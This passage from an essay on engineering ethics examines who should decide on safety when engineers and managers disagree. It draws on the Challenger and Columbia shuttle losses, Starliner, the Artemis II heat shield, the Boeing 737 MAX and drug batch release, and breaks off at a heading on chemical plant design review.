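Mason treated the missing figure for the seal as a reason to give the decision to managers, although engineers often have to judge without a full calculation. Herkert (1991), in *Management's hat trick*, accused management of misusing the term "engineering judgment" in the Challenger case. On this view, the managers presented their own choice as a technical conclusion.

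The events of the caucus support the charge. Boisjoly recalled that the managers struggled to list data in favor of launching, and he thought the items they listed supported waiting. Yet Kilminster's fax read like an engineering assessment. If he had written that the company thought the risk worth taking, NASA would have known it was receiving a management decision.

Mason could reply that he and the other managers understood the motors and had reviewed the old tests on damaged O-rings. Managers who know enough engineering can make engineering judgments, and the textbook's wording allows them to make an engineering decision if engineering standards govern it. But Mason would then have had to follow those standards, and he had just told his vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat.

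NASA also used the term loosely. A NASA document from February 1985 contrasted numerical probabilities, used for uncrewed flights, with "engineering judgment", used for crewed ones, and added that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Only the first of these claims would be an engineering judgment.

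### Agreeing on a limit beforehand

Sorting decisions works best when people have already agreed on a limit. Johnson could reject the unsafe valve because it fell below the specification. NASA and Thiokol could have agreed months earlier on a minimum launch temperature for the O-rings. Engineers would have estimated the danger at each temperature and managers the cost of delay, and someone able to speak for the crew would have had to accept the remaining risk. On the evening of 27 January, the engineers would only have had to check the forecast against the limit. People who set a limit in advance don't know which launch it will stop, so they have less reason to relax it for a particular customer.

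The limit has to be clear about what it covers, unlike the 40 to 90°F range that McDonald and Mulloy argued over at Kennedy.

No one can set a limit for every danger in advance. When a new danger appears, engineers should report how likely they think a failure is, how unsure they are, and what they left out of the estimate. A manager who rejects the estimate is making an engineering judgment and should have to defend it to engineers. If the manager accepts the estimate but still wants to go ahead, he or she is judging what risk is acceptable, and should have to defend that judgment to the people in danger or someone who represents them. Mason called the launch a management decision, but the reasons in Kilminster's fax were about whether the seals would hold, so the managers should have had to convince Boisjoly and Thompson.

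## Whether engineers and managers judge risk differently

Who has the last word on safety matters mainly when engineers and managers reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If this happens often, we need to know why. Differences in training cannot explain the disagreement before the Challenger launch because, according to Davis, nearly all the managers involved were engineers themselves.

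### Interviews at ten companies

Davis and several colleagues interviewed 60 engineers and managers at ten companies to find out how they made technical decisions when there had been no disaster. Nine of the companies were manufacturers and one was a construction firm. The smallest employed four engineers and the largest more than ten thousand. Each interview took about 90 minutes and was held on company premises during working hours. The interviewers promised not to name anyone.

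The companies were probably better than average. The researchers approached only firms where one of them knew somebody, and most were near Chicago. Each company knew the project was about ethics and chose which employees to offer. Davis expected companies with a bad conscience to refuse, but none of the ten refused. He thought they had mostly offered whoever was free that day.

He had expected engineers to set out the options and managers to choose. Some interviewees began by describing their work this way and then contradicted themselves. One engineer who said that "the boss typically wins" added that this had never happened to him. In practice, a manager who disliked an engineer's recommendation because of its cost or timing explained why, and the two kept talking until the engineer agreed or they compromised. If they disagreed about how something would perform, they asked someone else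 who knew the subject or tested it.

Davis thought this search for agreement rested on shared assumptions that technical disagreements are about facts, that competent people who have the same information and still can't agree don't have enough information to decide well, and that it is better to wait than to decide badly unless there is an emergency. Mason also saw that his engineers were not going to agree, but he took this as a reason for managers to decide that night.

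Managers did usually think first about cost and the customer, while engineers thought first about safety and quality. Both groups told Davis that an engineer who becomes a manager has to stop focusing on technical detail and take a broader view. But the two groups had learned a good deal about each other's concerns by arguing out their disagreements. This was harder at the one company where some managers had never been engineers. An engineer there said he had to explain things to his manager in "baby talk", and that the manager then passed on his recommendations incorrectly.

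Davis called four of the companies engineer-oriented and six customer-oriented. At the engineer-oriented companies, quality came before everything except safety, and people were proud of turning customers down. "If a customer wants to take a chance, we won't go along," one manager said. At the customer-oriented companies, the standard was whatever the customer wanted or would accept. If a batch of parts missed the specification, a manager might ask the customer whether to ship it anyway. One manager at these companies said that time often conflicted with quality, and then "you have to decide which hat to wear". Managers there expected engineers to argue for quality, but they treated that as one side of an argument.

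Davis also heard about companies that cared mainly about financial results, but only from people describing a former employer or how their present one used to work. One manager recalled, with obvious pain, being asked to adjust test results so that a product could ship.

Many engineers at the customer-oriented companies said they should have the last word on safety, but claimed it on nothing else. Managers agreed. One said it was fine to overrule an engineer on a business issue, but on safety or exposure to dangerous materials "the engineer should have the last word". People at the engineer-oriented companies mentioned safety less often and treated it as part of quality. A manager at one of them called such matters "pretty much black and white".

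These answers are good evidence of what people in well-run companies consider proper, but weaker evidence of what they would do under pressure from an impatient customer. Davis did not report a case in which an engineer had used their final say to stop a project.

An engineer who has the last word on safety can still be overruled if a superior decides that safety is not involved. One engineer-oriented company agreed to make a cheap part for a pleasure-boat engine, against the advice of the engineer in charge. The part would wear out quickly at full power, but pleasure boats seldom run that way for long. The engineer's superior decided that there was "no safety issue even if the motor fails" and required the customer to take legal responsibility. A few years later a towboat builder bought the customer's business and put the engine in its towboats, where the part failed after a few hundred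 hours. Everyone who told Davis the story regretted the damage to the company's reputation, but losing an engine can also be dangerous for a boat that is towing another.

### Company B

At one large customer-oriented manufacturer, which Davis called Company B, engineers and managers no longer understood each other. Managers got better benefits and different office space, and one engineer said the two groups were "in separate camps". Almost all the engineers said that managers withheld technical information from them, which the managers all denied. Davis thought the managers were sincere. They withheld facts about costs or a possible overseas buyer because they didn't see what these had to do with engineering.

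Senior managers at Company B also did some of the engineering themselves and sometimes sent down sketches of what they wanted. One engineer described a seal that his manager insisted should work. When it didn't, the question changed from whether the seal worked to "how much leakage is O.K.", and the company went ahead with the seal.

The company had staked a lot of money on a new technology, and its future might depend on the result. The engineers and the newly promoted managers often brought up the risk, but the experienced managers never mentioned it. One of them denied that the company took risks at all. A group leader said that people at his level knew all the problems, but added, "Lots of things we don't tell unless asked". Senior managers had hired a motivational consultant to help the project along. One engineer said this made people feel "out of step" when they reported that something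 would not work.

Davis saw a resemblance to NASA, although the danger here was to the company's money and nobody yet knew whether the engineers were right. One case among ten companies is too few to show how common such breakdowns are, but the sample favored good firms, so the true share is probably higher.

The newly promoted managers had the same training as the experienced managers and a similar job, yet they saw the risk as the engineers did. One of them had been promoted only a few weeks earlier. They may have had more recent information, which would suggest that managers become less aware of a risk as they lose touch with the people working on it.

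### Feynman's estimates

Feynman found a much wider gap at NASA. In an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 (Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*). The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

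The engineers were much closer to the truth. The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and the crew died on two of them. At a risk of 1 in 100 per mission, we would expect one or two losses in 135 missions. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing even one shuttle would have been about 1 in 740.

NASA could have known this from the history of rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable after excluding the early flights of new designs. He thought special care with parts and inspections might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that it could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

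Feynman also made a rough estimate for the shuttle's three main engines, which are separate from the boosters. These engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in all and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of a surprise per engine on each mission was

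500 ÷ 250,000 = 1/500.

He allowed for some failures affecting only one engine, and concluded that the chance of losing a mission this way could not be put below 1 in 500. Known faults that engineers had not yet fixed would add to that risk. Other people's estimates for the engines varied enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
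| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers were the most optimistic, but the engineers also disagreed widely with one another, and not all of their estimates were cautious. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated the risk to be ten times as high as NASA's managers did, and the consultant's estimate was at least a hundred times as high as Rocketdyne's.

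Davis recounted a meeting at which Feynman asked three engineers and their manager about the engines. The manager had assured Feynman that there were no disagreements, since he too had trained as an engineer. The engineers each put the chance of failure at about 1 in 200. The manager first said the engines were 100% reliable, but when Feynman pressed him, he put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

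Davis warned against giving this gap too much weight. He wrote that the probability of failure only seems to be a fact anyone could look up, and that the matter was more complicated than Feynman or his interviewees had suggested. He also noted that Feynman found no such gap between the engineers and managers working on the shuttle's computers and sensors, who communicated well. So the difference between the two jobs does not by itself explain the gap.

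NASA's managers may not have believed their own figure for the shuttle's reliability. Feynman thought they exaggerated it "to the point of fantasy", perhaps for the benefit of outsiders. If so, he was comparing what engineers thought with what managers felt they had to say. That would still be a good reason not to rely on the managers' figure, but the figure would be weaker evidence of how they judged risk.

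He found that NASA had gradually relaxed its standards for the engines. The FAA counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA officials came to count only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They also limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. But inspectors had found cracks at 1,375 seconds, and these could have formed at any time since the previous inspection at 1,100 seconds.

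### How O-ring damage came to seem normal

Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA and Thiokol had gradually accepted more O-ring damage over the years, each time for reasons that seemed sound, and that engineers had taken part in this as much as managers. She called this process the "normalization of deviance". As Lynch and Kline explain in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (2000), she rejected the usual story that managers knew the launch was unsafe and put the schedule first.

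The space shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to erode, but on the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers blamed a defect in the putty that shielded the joint. In August 1984 they found soot behind a primary ring, but so little that they concluded such leaks would stop by themselves before doing much harm.

NASA then raised the pressure of the leak test from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal. The engineers expected the stronger test to push the primary ring out of place and cause more leaks. They judged the risk tolerable because they believed the leaks would stop by themselves.

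In 1985 the engineers saw worse damage than ever before. One ring, in a joint near the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches. They decided that it had never seated properly, perhaps because of a hair or a piece of lint, and that a weaker leak test had failed to show this. They raised the test pressure back to 200 pounds per square inch. When a flight in January 1986 returned with erosion in three joints, the damage was "within the experience base" and surprised nobody.

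Lynch and Kline point out that people can in this way come to accept a level of risk they would never have accepted in a single step. Kilminster's fax, which cited a threefold margin for erosion, shows how far the process had gone. Feynman compared such a joint to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Such a bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

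Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure to keep flying. She thought the pressure affected what people regarded as normal, so they didn't have to choose knowingly between the schedule and safety. She also found that information didn't reach the people who needed it. For example, NASA decided in 1982 that the seal had no backup, but nobody officially told Thiokol's engineers, and NASA then waived the rule that would have applied.

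Her account fits the years up to early 1985 better than the last months before the accident, when engineers and managers no longer agreed about the risk they had accepted together for years. By August 1985, Boisjoly had warned of a catastrophe and Thompson had called for thicker spacers and larger O-rings as a stopgap while flights continued. Boisjoly later wrote, with the philosopher Wade Robison and two others, that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until somebody had found and fixed the problem. NASA had decided that summer to keep flying during a redesign, so they felt unable to raise this again on the eve of the launch. They asked for a temperature limit instead, although they did not trust the joint at any temperature.

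Lynch and Kline therefore considered the story about hats a poor way to teach engineers about ethics, because it leads students to expect that "corporate evil will enter the stage like Darth Vader" and that they will only need the courage to resist. By the time an engineer sees the danger, years of earlier decisions may have made it hard to avert. Vaughan doubted that any reorganization could reliably prevent such mistakes. Lynch and Kline were more hopeful because they thought engineers could learn to notice when they were explaining away a warning in their daily work.

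### Whether anyone was to blame

The philosopher Robert Allinson thought Vaughan had excused people who should have known better. She had written of the managers that "Following rules, doing their jobs, they made a mistake", and that the decision was unlikely to have been any different. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, replied that this treated people as parts of a machine, when in fact they had choices and made bad ones.

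Allinson took much of his evidence from Vaughan's own book. She had described how NASA's top administrators cut the budget for safety staff and reduced testing, which he thought was hard to call a routine mistake. By his account, NASA had also picked Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four for engineering, and had dropped plans for escape rockets to save weight. Vaughan maintained that no system could have saved the crew while the boosters were burning. Allinson answered that the crew cabin had separated from the shuttle and that a parachute might have saved the people in it.

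Vaughan and Allinson also disagreed about the burden of proof. Vaughan wrote that it had moved to Thiokol's engineers because they had changed their position. Allinson thought it always rests on whoever wants to put lives at risk. Allinson's view is better. Engineers who change their minds about a danger are doing their job, and requiring them to prove their case whenever they do would discourage them from speaking up.

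Allinson was also right to reject the idea that the decision could hardly have gone differently. Thiokol did decide differently for part of that evening, when Lund recommended waiting and Kilminster stood by his engineers. But Vaughan's account of how people came to accept the damage doesn't depend on that idea, and Allinson did little to refute her account. He also overstated his case by writing that the engineers had voted unanimously against the launch, when Mason never polled them.

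The two explanations apply partly to different people. The administrators who cut safety staff were far from the teleconference and knew they were giving something up. The people on the call had spent years inside a system that treated O-ring damage as normal. We can blame them less for seeing it that way, but they still had to answer an engineer who told them that the next launch was outside their experience.

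Werhane (1991), in *Engineers and management*, had already combined the two kinds of explanation. She attributed the accident partly to the different perceptions and priorities of engineers and managers, to their preoccupation with their roles, and to the contrast between the corporate cultures of Thiokol and its parent company, Morton. But she also held individual engineers, as well as managers, responsible for failing to take personal responsibility.

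Her point about roles fits the testimony well. Mulloy did not take the question above his own level, McDonald left the recommendation to his colleagues in Utah, and Boisjoly left the decision to his managers. Each had a respectable reason, but the people who could have stopped the launch never heard about the objection.

### What the engineers could have shown

The engineers may also have presented their evidence badly, as Edward Tufte, an expert on charts, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He found that none of the 13 charts Thiokol's engineers had prepared for NASA showed O-ring damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. By his count, 92% of the temperature data was missing. The charts also left out the flights without damage, which were needed to see whether cold made a difference.

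Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have used. It plots each flight's damage score against temperature. The flight at 53°F scores 11 and the one at 75°F scores 4, and the forecast for Challenger is far colder than the temperature at any earlier launch. With such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

Robison, Boisjoly and their co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data, but had received none of it. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights with blow-by. Air temperature would not have been a good substitute, because on the January 1985 flight the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F. Tufte's chart mixed air and O-ring temperatures.

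They also thought he had measured the wrong thing. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal in time, and blow-by was the sign of that.

According to one account, the engineers argued that NASA should not launch so far outside the conditions in which the boosters had flown. They never claimed to have proved that cold was the cause. Some of the evidence was against them. Thiokol had fired four full-size motors on the ground with the O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and the rings had held, even though a motor strapped down on its side undergoes more stress than one in flight. The engineers gave more weight to the results of actual launches.

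Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but it would be unfair to blame the engineers, as Tufte did, for leaving out figures they had asked for and not been given. Tufte was still right that the undamaged flights mattered. The statisticians who later estimated the danger used all 23 earlier launches for which they had data, and NASA and Thiokol had months to do the same.

Boisjoly and Mulloy disagreed about how to act on the same incomplete evidence. Boisjoly wanted to stay within the range of temperatures that had worked so far, while Mulloy wanted to keep the existing launch rules until somebody showed that they were wrong. A better chart might have persuaded Mulloy. Their jobs may have made these responses more natural, but Mulloy's was common at NASA, and Thiokol's own engineers had gone along with it for years.

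### Experiments on business and ethical framing

Psychologists have tested whether people behave differently when they think of a decision as a business matter. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business*, Ann Tenbrunsel, a professor of business ethics at Notre Dame, reported that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision as an ethical one. Only about 44% did when they saw the same decision as a business one. She thought that calling the Challenger launch a "management decision" had helped the managers lose sight of the lives at stake.

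The figures most likely come from research reported in Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants chose between cooperating with others and looking after their own interests, and in some versions they risked a penalty for not cooperating. In the first two of the three studies, a weak penalty led to less cooperation than no penalty. The second study suggested that the penalty had changed how people saw the decision, since those facing a small fine were more likely to see it as a business decision.

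If this is the source, the figures do not show what happens when someone is told to put on a management hat, because the experimenters chose the penalty but let participants decide for themselves whether the question was an ethical one. People who already meant to cooperate may have been more likely to describe it that way, so the difference between 94% and 44% probably exaggerates the effect of the label.

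Later experiments give better evidence that the label matters. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021) found in *It's Just Business* that putting people in a business frame of mind affected how much they misrepresented the facts. Those who thought in business terms paid more attention to costs and benefits and less to other people. By changing these habits of thought, the researchers could reduce or increase the misrepresentation. In early versions of the research, they had also expected a business frame to make people think more about themselves, but they found no sign that it did.

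This last result may help explain Lund's change of mind, since he could have stopped thinking about the crew without becoming more selfish. But misrepresenting facts is different from misjudging a danger, and Kilminster did admit in his fax that cold would slow the seals. The experimenters measured honesty and cooperation, and did not compare engineers with managers or ask how likely a machine was to fail.

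Reminding people about ethics may not be enough to counter a business frame. Many large companies give employees questions to ask themselves, such as whether a decision would hurt the company's reputation if it became public. *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations* reports an experiment with 1,986 participants in which merely showing people such questions did not affect their decisions.

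Another person's objection seems to work better. *Ethical champions, emotions, framing, and team ethical decision making* describes two experiments in which teams made decisions as entrepreneurs. The researchers planted someone in some teams to raise ethical concerns, and those teams made more ethical decisions because their members became more aware of the issue. This worked whether the objector was sympathetic or angry, although people disliked the angry ones more. Some ordinary participants also spoke up, using business arguments to defend the ethical choice.

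Boisjoly and Thompson objected forcefully but failed to change the decision. One difference from the experiments is that the objectors there belonged to the group that made the decision. At Thiokol, Mason let the engineers speak and then polled only the managers.

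## Whether a technical veto prevents bad decisions

Boisjoly and Thompson could argue against the launch, but nobody at Thiokol needed their agreement. In some organizations, technical staff have to agree before a project or product can go ahead.

| Who can say no | Who employs them | What they can block | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | NASA, but outside the project | Exceptions to technical and safety requirements | Senior officials, up to the NASA Administrator |
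| Boeing staff who check designs for the US regulator | Boeing | A finding that a design meets the rules | The regulator, but officially no Boeing manager |
| The quality unit at a US drug maker | The drug maker | Release of a batch | Nobody in the company |
| The Qualified Person at a European drug maker | Usually the drug maker | Release of a batch | Nobody in the company |
| The team reviewing a chemical plant's design for hazards | Mostly the plant's owner | A design with unanswered safety questions | The owner's managers |

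### The requests for pictures of Columbia

NASA had no independent technical authority when it launched the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. As Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

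NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) explains that the designers worried because parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. But foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as NASA and Thiokol had got used to damaged O-rings.

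Some engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to its report, as posted on Spaceflight Now. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for military images. He agreed to look into it.

On the sixth day of the flight, contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team of more than 30 members, including Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer. According to a NASA case study (2013), the group should have become a "Tiger Team" under the agency's own procedures, with clearly defined roles and responsibilities. It had the right engineers but no formal standing with the managers running the flight.

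Linda Ham chaired that group of managers and was also acting manager of launch integration, which the board considered a conflict of interest. She had heard that somebody might want pictures but told reporters she never learned of the engineers' requests. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request and that a top headquarters official turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency.

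Rocha wrote an e-mail saying that it was wrong, and "bordering on irresponsible", to refuse to get pictures, but he never sent it. The board found that engineers had to prove that a situation was unsafe, as they had before Challenger. This time the demand was circular, because they needed the pictures to show how bad the damage was.

Rocha needed the power to order an inspection. The power to stop the mission would not have helped him, since Columbia was already in orbit and had to come down. Even if an inspection had produced good pictures, NASA might not have been able to save the crew. The board's analysts later worked out how a second shuttle could have rescued them, but the plan would have required an early decision and a great deal of luck.

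The engineers also should have calculated the force of the impact but did not. Another NASA (2013) case study gives a simple calculation, which puts the force at thousands of pounds, more than the panel on the wing's edge could withstand.

### The authority the board wanted and the one NASA has

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that NASA's existing safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The board therefore wanted to take decisions about technical requirements away from the shuttle program. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as reported by the journalist Graham Warwick.

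The board recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers (permissions to depart from a technical standard). According to the text on Spaceflight Now, the authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's cost or schedule. Under this system, Ham could not have decided alone that the foam strike was a maintenance matter.

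NASA built a weaker system, with technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, archived in 2008, explains that engineers in this role are funded separately from the project and that the engineering managers at their NASA center sign their performance appraisals. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that a NASA council reviewed the arrangement that year and kept the independent funding.

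The technical authorities approve waivers of the requirements they oversee, but the program manager "remains responsible for the safe conduct" of the program, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. If the two disagree, they take the dispute up the hierarchy, if necessary as far as the Administrator, a presidential appointee. Slides from NASA (2023) describe the aim as a "healthy tension" between engineers and project managers. So the engineers can force a dispute to a higher level, but they do not make the final decision.

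Under NASA's program rules, a decision that puts human life at risk also needs the consent of the people taking the risk or their official spokesperson. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the program manager must formally accept it. As written, the rules combine all three answers to the question of who should decide, and none of the three parties can properly accept the risk on behalf of the other two.

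Any employee can also file a formal dissent. NASA used to call this a "dissenting opinion", but changed the name in 2020 because, according to an internal memo, the old name suggested that a dissent could rest on something other than data. The change is a sensible guard against vague objections, but it could work against an engineer who objects that the data do not exist. Boisjoly, for example, had little more than a few photographs, a bench test and a judgment that the change was "away from goodness".

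Some experts who reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 doubted that new structures were enough. SpaceRef published their view that NASA's leaders had focused on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again, and had missed chances to deal with "dysfunctional organizational behavior".

### Bringing Starliner home empty

The arrangement faced a difficult test in 2024, when NASA had to decide whether two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule. The capsule had carried them to the International Space Station in June on its first flight with a crew. As it approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them recovered.

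Engineers tested a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat made a Teflon part swell and block the propellant. They could not work out how much the crew could use the thrusters on the way down before the thrusters lost power again. Boeing had publicly said it was confident in the spacecraft.

NASA decided on 24 August to return Starliner without its crew, at a review chaired by Ken Bowersox, its head of space operations. NASA (2024) had said that officials would hear and settle any formal dissents at this review, but there were none. The groups Bowersox polled included all three technical authorities, the program's managers and the directors of four NASA centers (SpacePolicyOnline, 2024), and they agreed unanimously. Wayne Hale, by then retired, said he had expected more disagreement.

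The independent engineers appear to have succeeded here without anyone having to use a veto, but caution was easier than it had been at Thiokol. The astronauts were safe on the station, another company's capsule could bring them home, and NASA had 11 weeks to decide. Even so, Bowersox and Steve Stich, who managed the program, both called the decision very close, according to SpaceNews.

Starliner landed safely in September. One of the crew capsule's 12 thrusters failed, but The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that officials said none of the problems on the way down would have prevented Wilmore and Williams from returning safely. A later investigation, however, found that the failure had left the capsule with only one working thruster for one direction of control, and that losing that thruster too would have killed any crew aboard.

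NASA published the investigators' 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that they interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Some thought that Boeing and the program's managers were lobbying for Starliner instead of analyzing it, and one said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". One recalled "yelling in meetings", although Stich had denied in 2024 that the meetings involved yelling and screaming.

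Engineers may have had to fight for a decision that looked unanimous by the time of the vote. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, thought the agency had made this worse by not declaring a mishap while Starliner was in orbit. Declaring one would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return.

The technical authorities did less well before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. The investigators thought this decision misrepresented how serious the problem was.

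In a passage quoted by Aerospace America, the investigators also found that NASA's hands-off contract with Boeing had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently. Engineers who don't know how a thruster works are poorly placed to reject it. NASA also wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and Administrator Jared Isaacman admitted that this aim had influenced engineering decisions, according to the agency. In the five years before the flight, the program had spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so a long series of tests could often have threatened the schedule.

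### The heat shield on Artemis II

When NASA's Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of its heat shield, which should burn away evenly, had broken off. After a long investigation, NASA concluded that the shield material was not permeable enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it.

The capsule for the next mission, Artemis II, already had its shield. In *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, Wattles reports that about 6% of the first shield's surface had been permeable, and that this part had not cracked. The new shield had no permeable areas. NASA decided to keep it and bring the capsule home on a steeper path, which would shorten the time it spent at the highest temperatures.

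Two heat shield experts who had left NASA, Charlie Camarda and Dan Rasky, thought the shield should not fly with a crew. Rasky called the plan "reckless" in The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Camarda's main technical objection was to a computer program NASA used to predict when the material would crack. The program could not predict how a crack would grow, and he thought that growth was what could destroy the shield.

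Isaacman invited Camarda and Danny Olivas to a three-hour meeting on 8 January 2026. Olivas, a former astronaut, had served on an independent team reviewing the problem and still had serious doubts. The decision was nearly final by then. According to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman opened by saying that he had accepted the plan to fly. NASA's engineers showed that the program's predictions matched laboratory tests and the cracking on the first flight. This persuaded Olivas, who still expected the shield to crack, but it did not persuade Camarda.

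Neither Camarda nor Rasky had formal power to stop the flight. Camarda had left NASA in 2019 and Rasky had retired in December 2025, so they could only appeal to the agency's leaders and the press. The managers who had authority over the decision were unanimous, as they had been over Starliner. Artemis II launched on 1 April with four astronauts.

Those astronauts knew about the flaw, unlike the Challenger crew. The commander, Reid Wiseman, told reporters that the shield would be safe if they kept to the new path. In October, *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer* (Dodson, 2026) announced that Koch, another member of the crew, would start in that post on 1 November. She would help lead the office responsible for the kind of judgment she had relied on as a crew member.

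The crew came home safely, and in October NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the shield had lost material in nine places, compared with 103 on the first flight. A safe landing alone would have been weak evidence, since even Camarda had thought one likely. The drop in damaged places is better evidence, because NASA's engineers had predicted that the steeper path would reduce the damage.

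If Camarda had held a veto, he would probably have blocked a flight that turned out well. NASA argued that a new shield would have brought its own uncertainties because the manufacturer would have had to change how it made the shield. But Camarda's deeper worry was that a success would convince NASA's leaders that they made decisions well, and one good flight cannot show whether he was wrong about that.

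### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a single sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic system called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

The Boeing employees who checked the design for the FAA could refuse to confirm that a part of the airplane met the rules. Formally, this gave them more power than NASA's engineers had. But Boeing chose, paid and promoted these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A committee of the US House of Representatives published these figures in 2020.

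The same committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. The FAA could not object to a danger it had not heard about, and the employees who were supposed to watch for such dangers on its behalf depended on Boeing for their careers.

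Specialists at the regulator could also be overruled. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables, which fragments from a broken engine could cut, but their managers accepted Boeing's design.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a company chooses for this work and to provide advisers whom these employees can consult directly. It also forbids the company to interfere with these employees. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganization had made retaliation harder but still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing these certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

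### Releasing a batch of medicine

Drug makers also employ the people who check their products, but the law makes those people harder to ignore. Since 1978, US rules have required every drug maker to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject each batch. In the European Union, a batch cannot go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person is a named individual with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and practical experience of testing medicines. A Qualified Person who neglects their duties can be suspended, and a manager who disagrees with their decision cannot lawfully sign instead.

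In 2021 workers at a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with material from a different vaccine. Tests caught the mistake before release, and the companies threw away enough to make up to 15 million doses, even though people badly wanted vaccines at the time. Nobody received a contaminated dose. This does not show that quality control at the factory was good, since congressional investigators later found that Emergent had tried to hide problems from inspectors and that nearly 400 million doses in all had been lost to poor quality.

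A quality unit also depends on honest records, because the person who signs for a batch can't judge it from invented test results. The US subsidiary of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 to selling substandard drugs and giving the Food and Drug Administration false information, and the company paid $500 million.

Deciding whether to release a drug batch is easier than deciding whether to launch a shuttle. The company and the regulator have already agreed on what the drug should contain, so the person signing mostly checks the batch against a limit, as Johnson did with the unsafe valve. Rejecting one batch rarely threatens the whole company. And because a factory makes many batches, rejecting some is routine, and managers can plan for it.

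### Reviewing a chemical plant before anyone builds it

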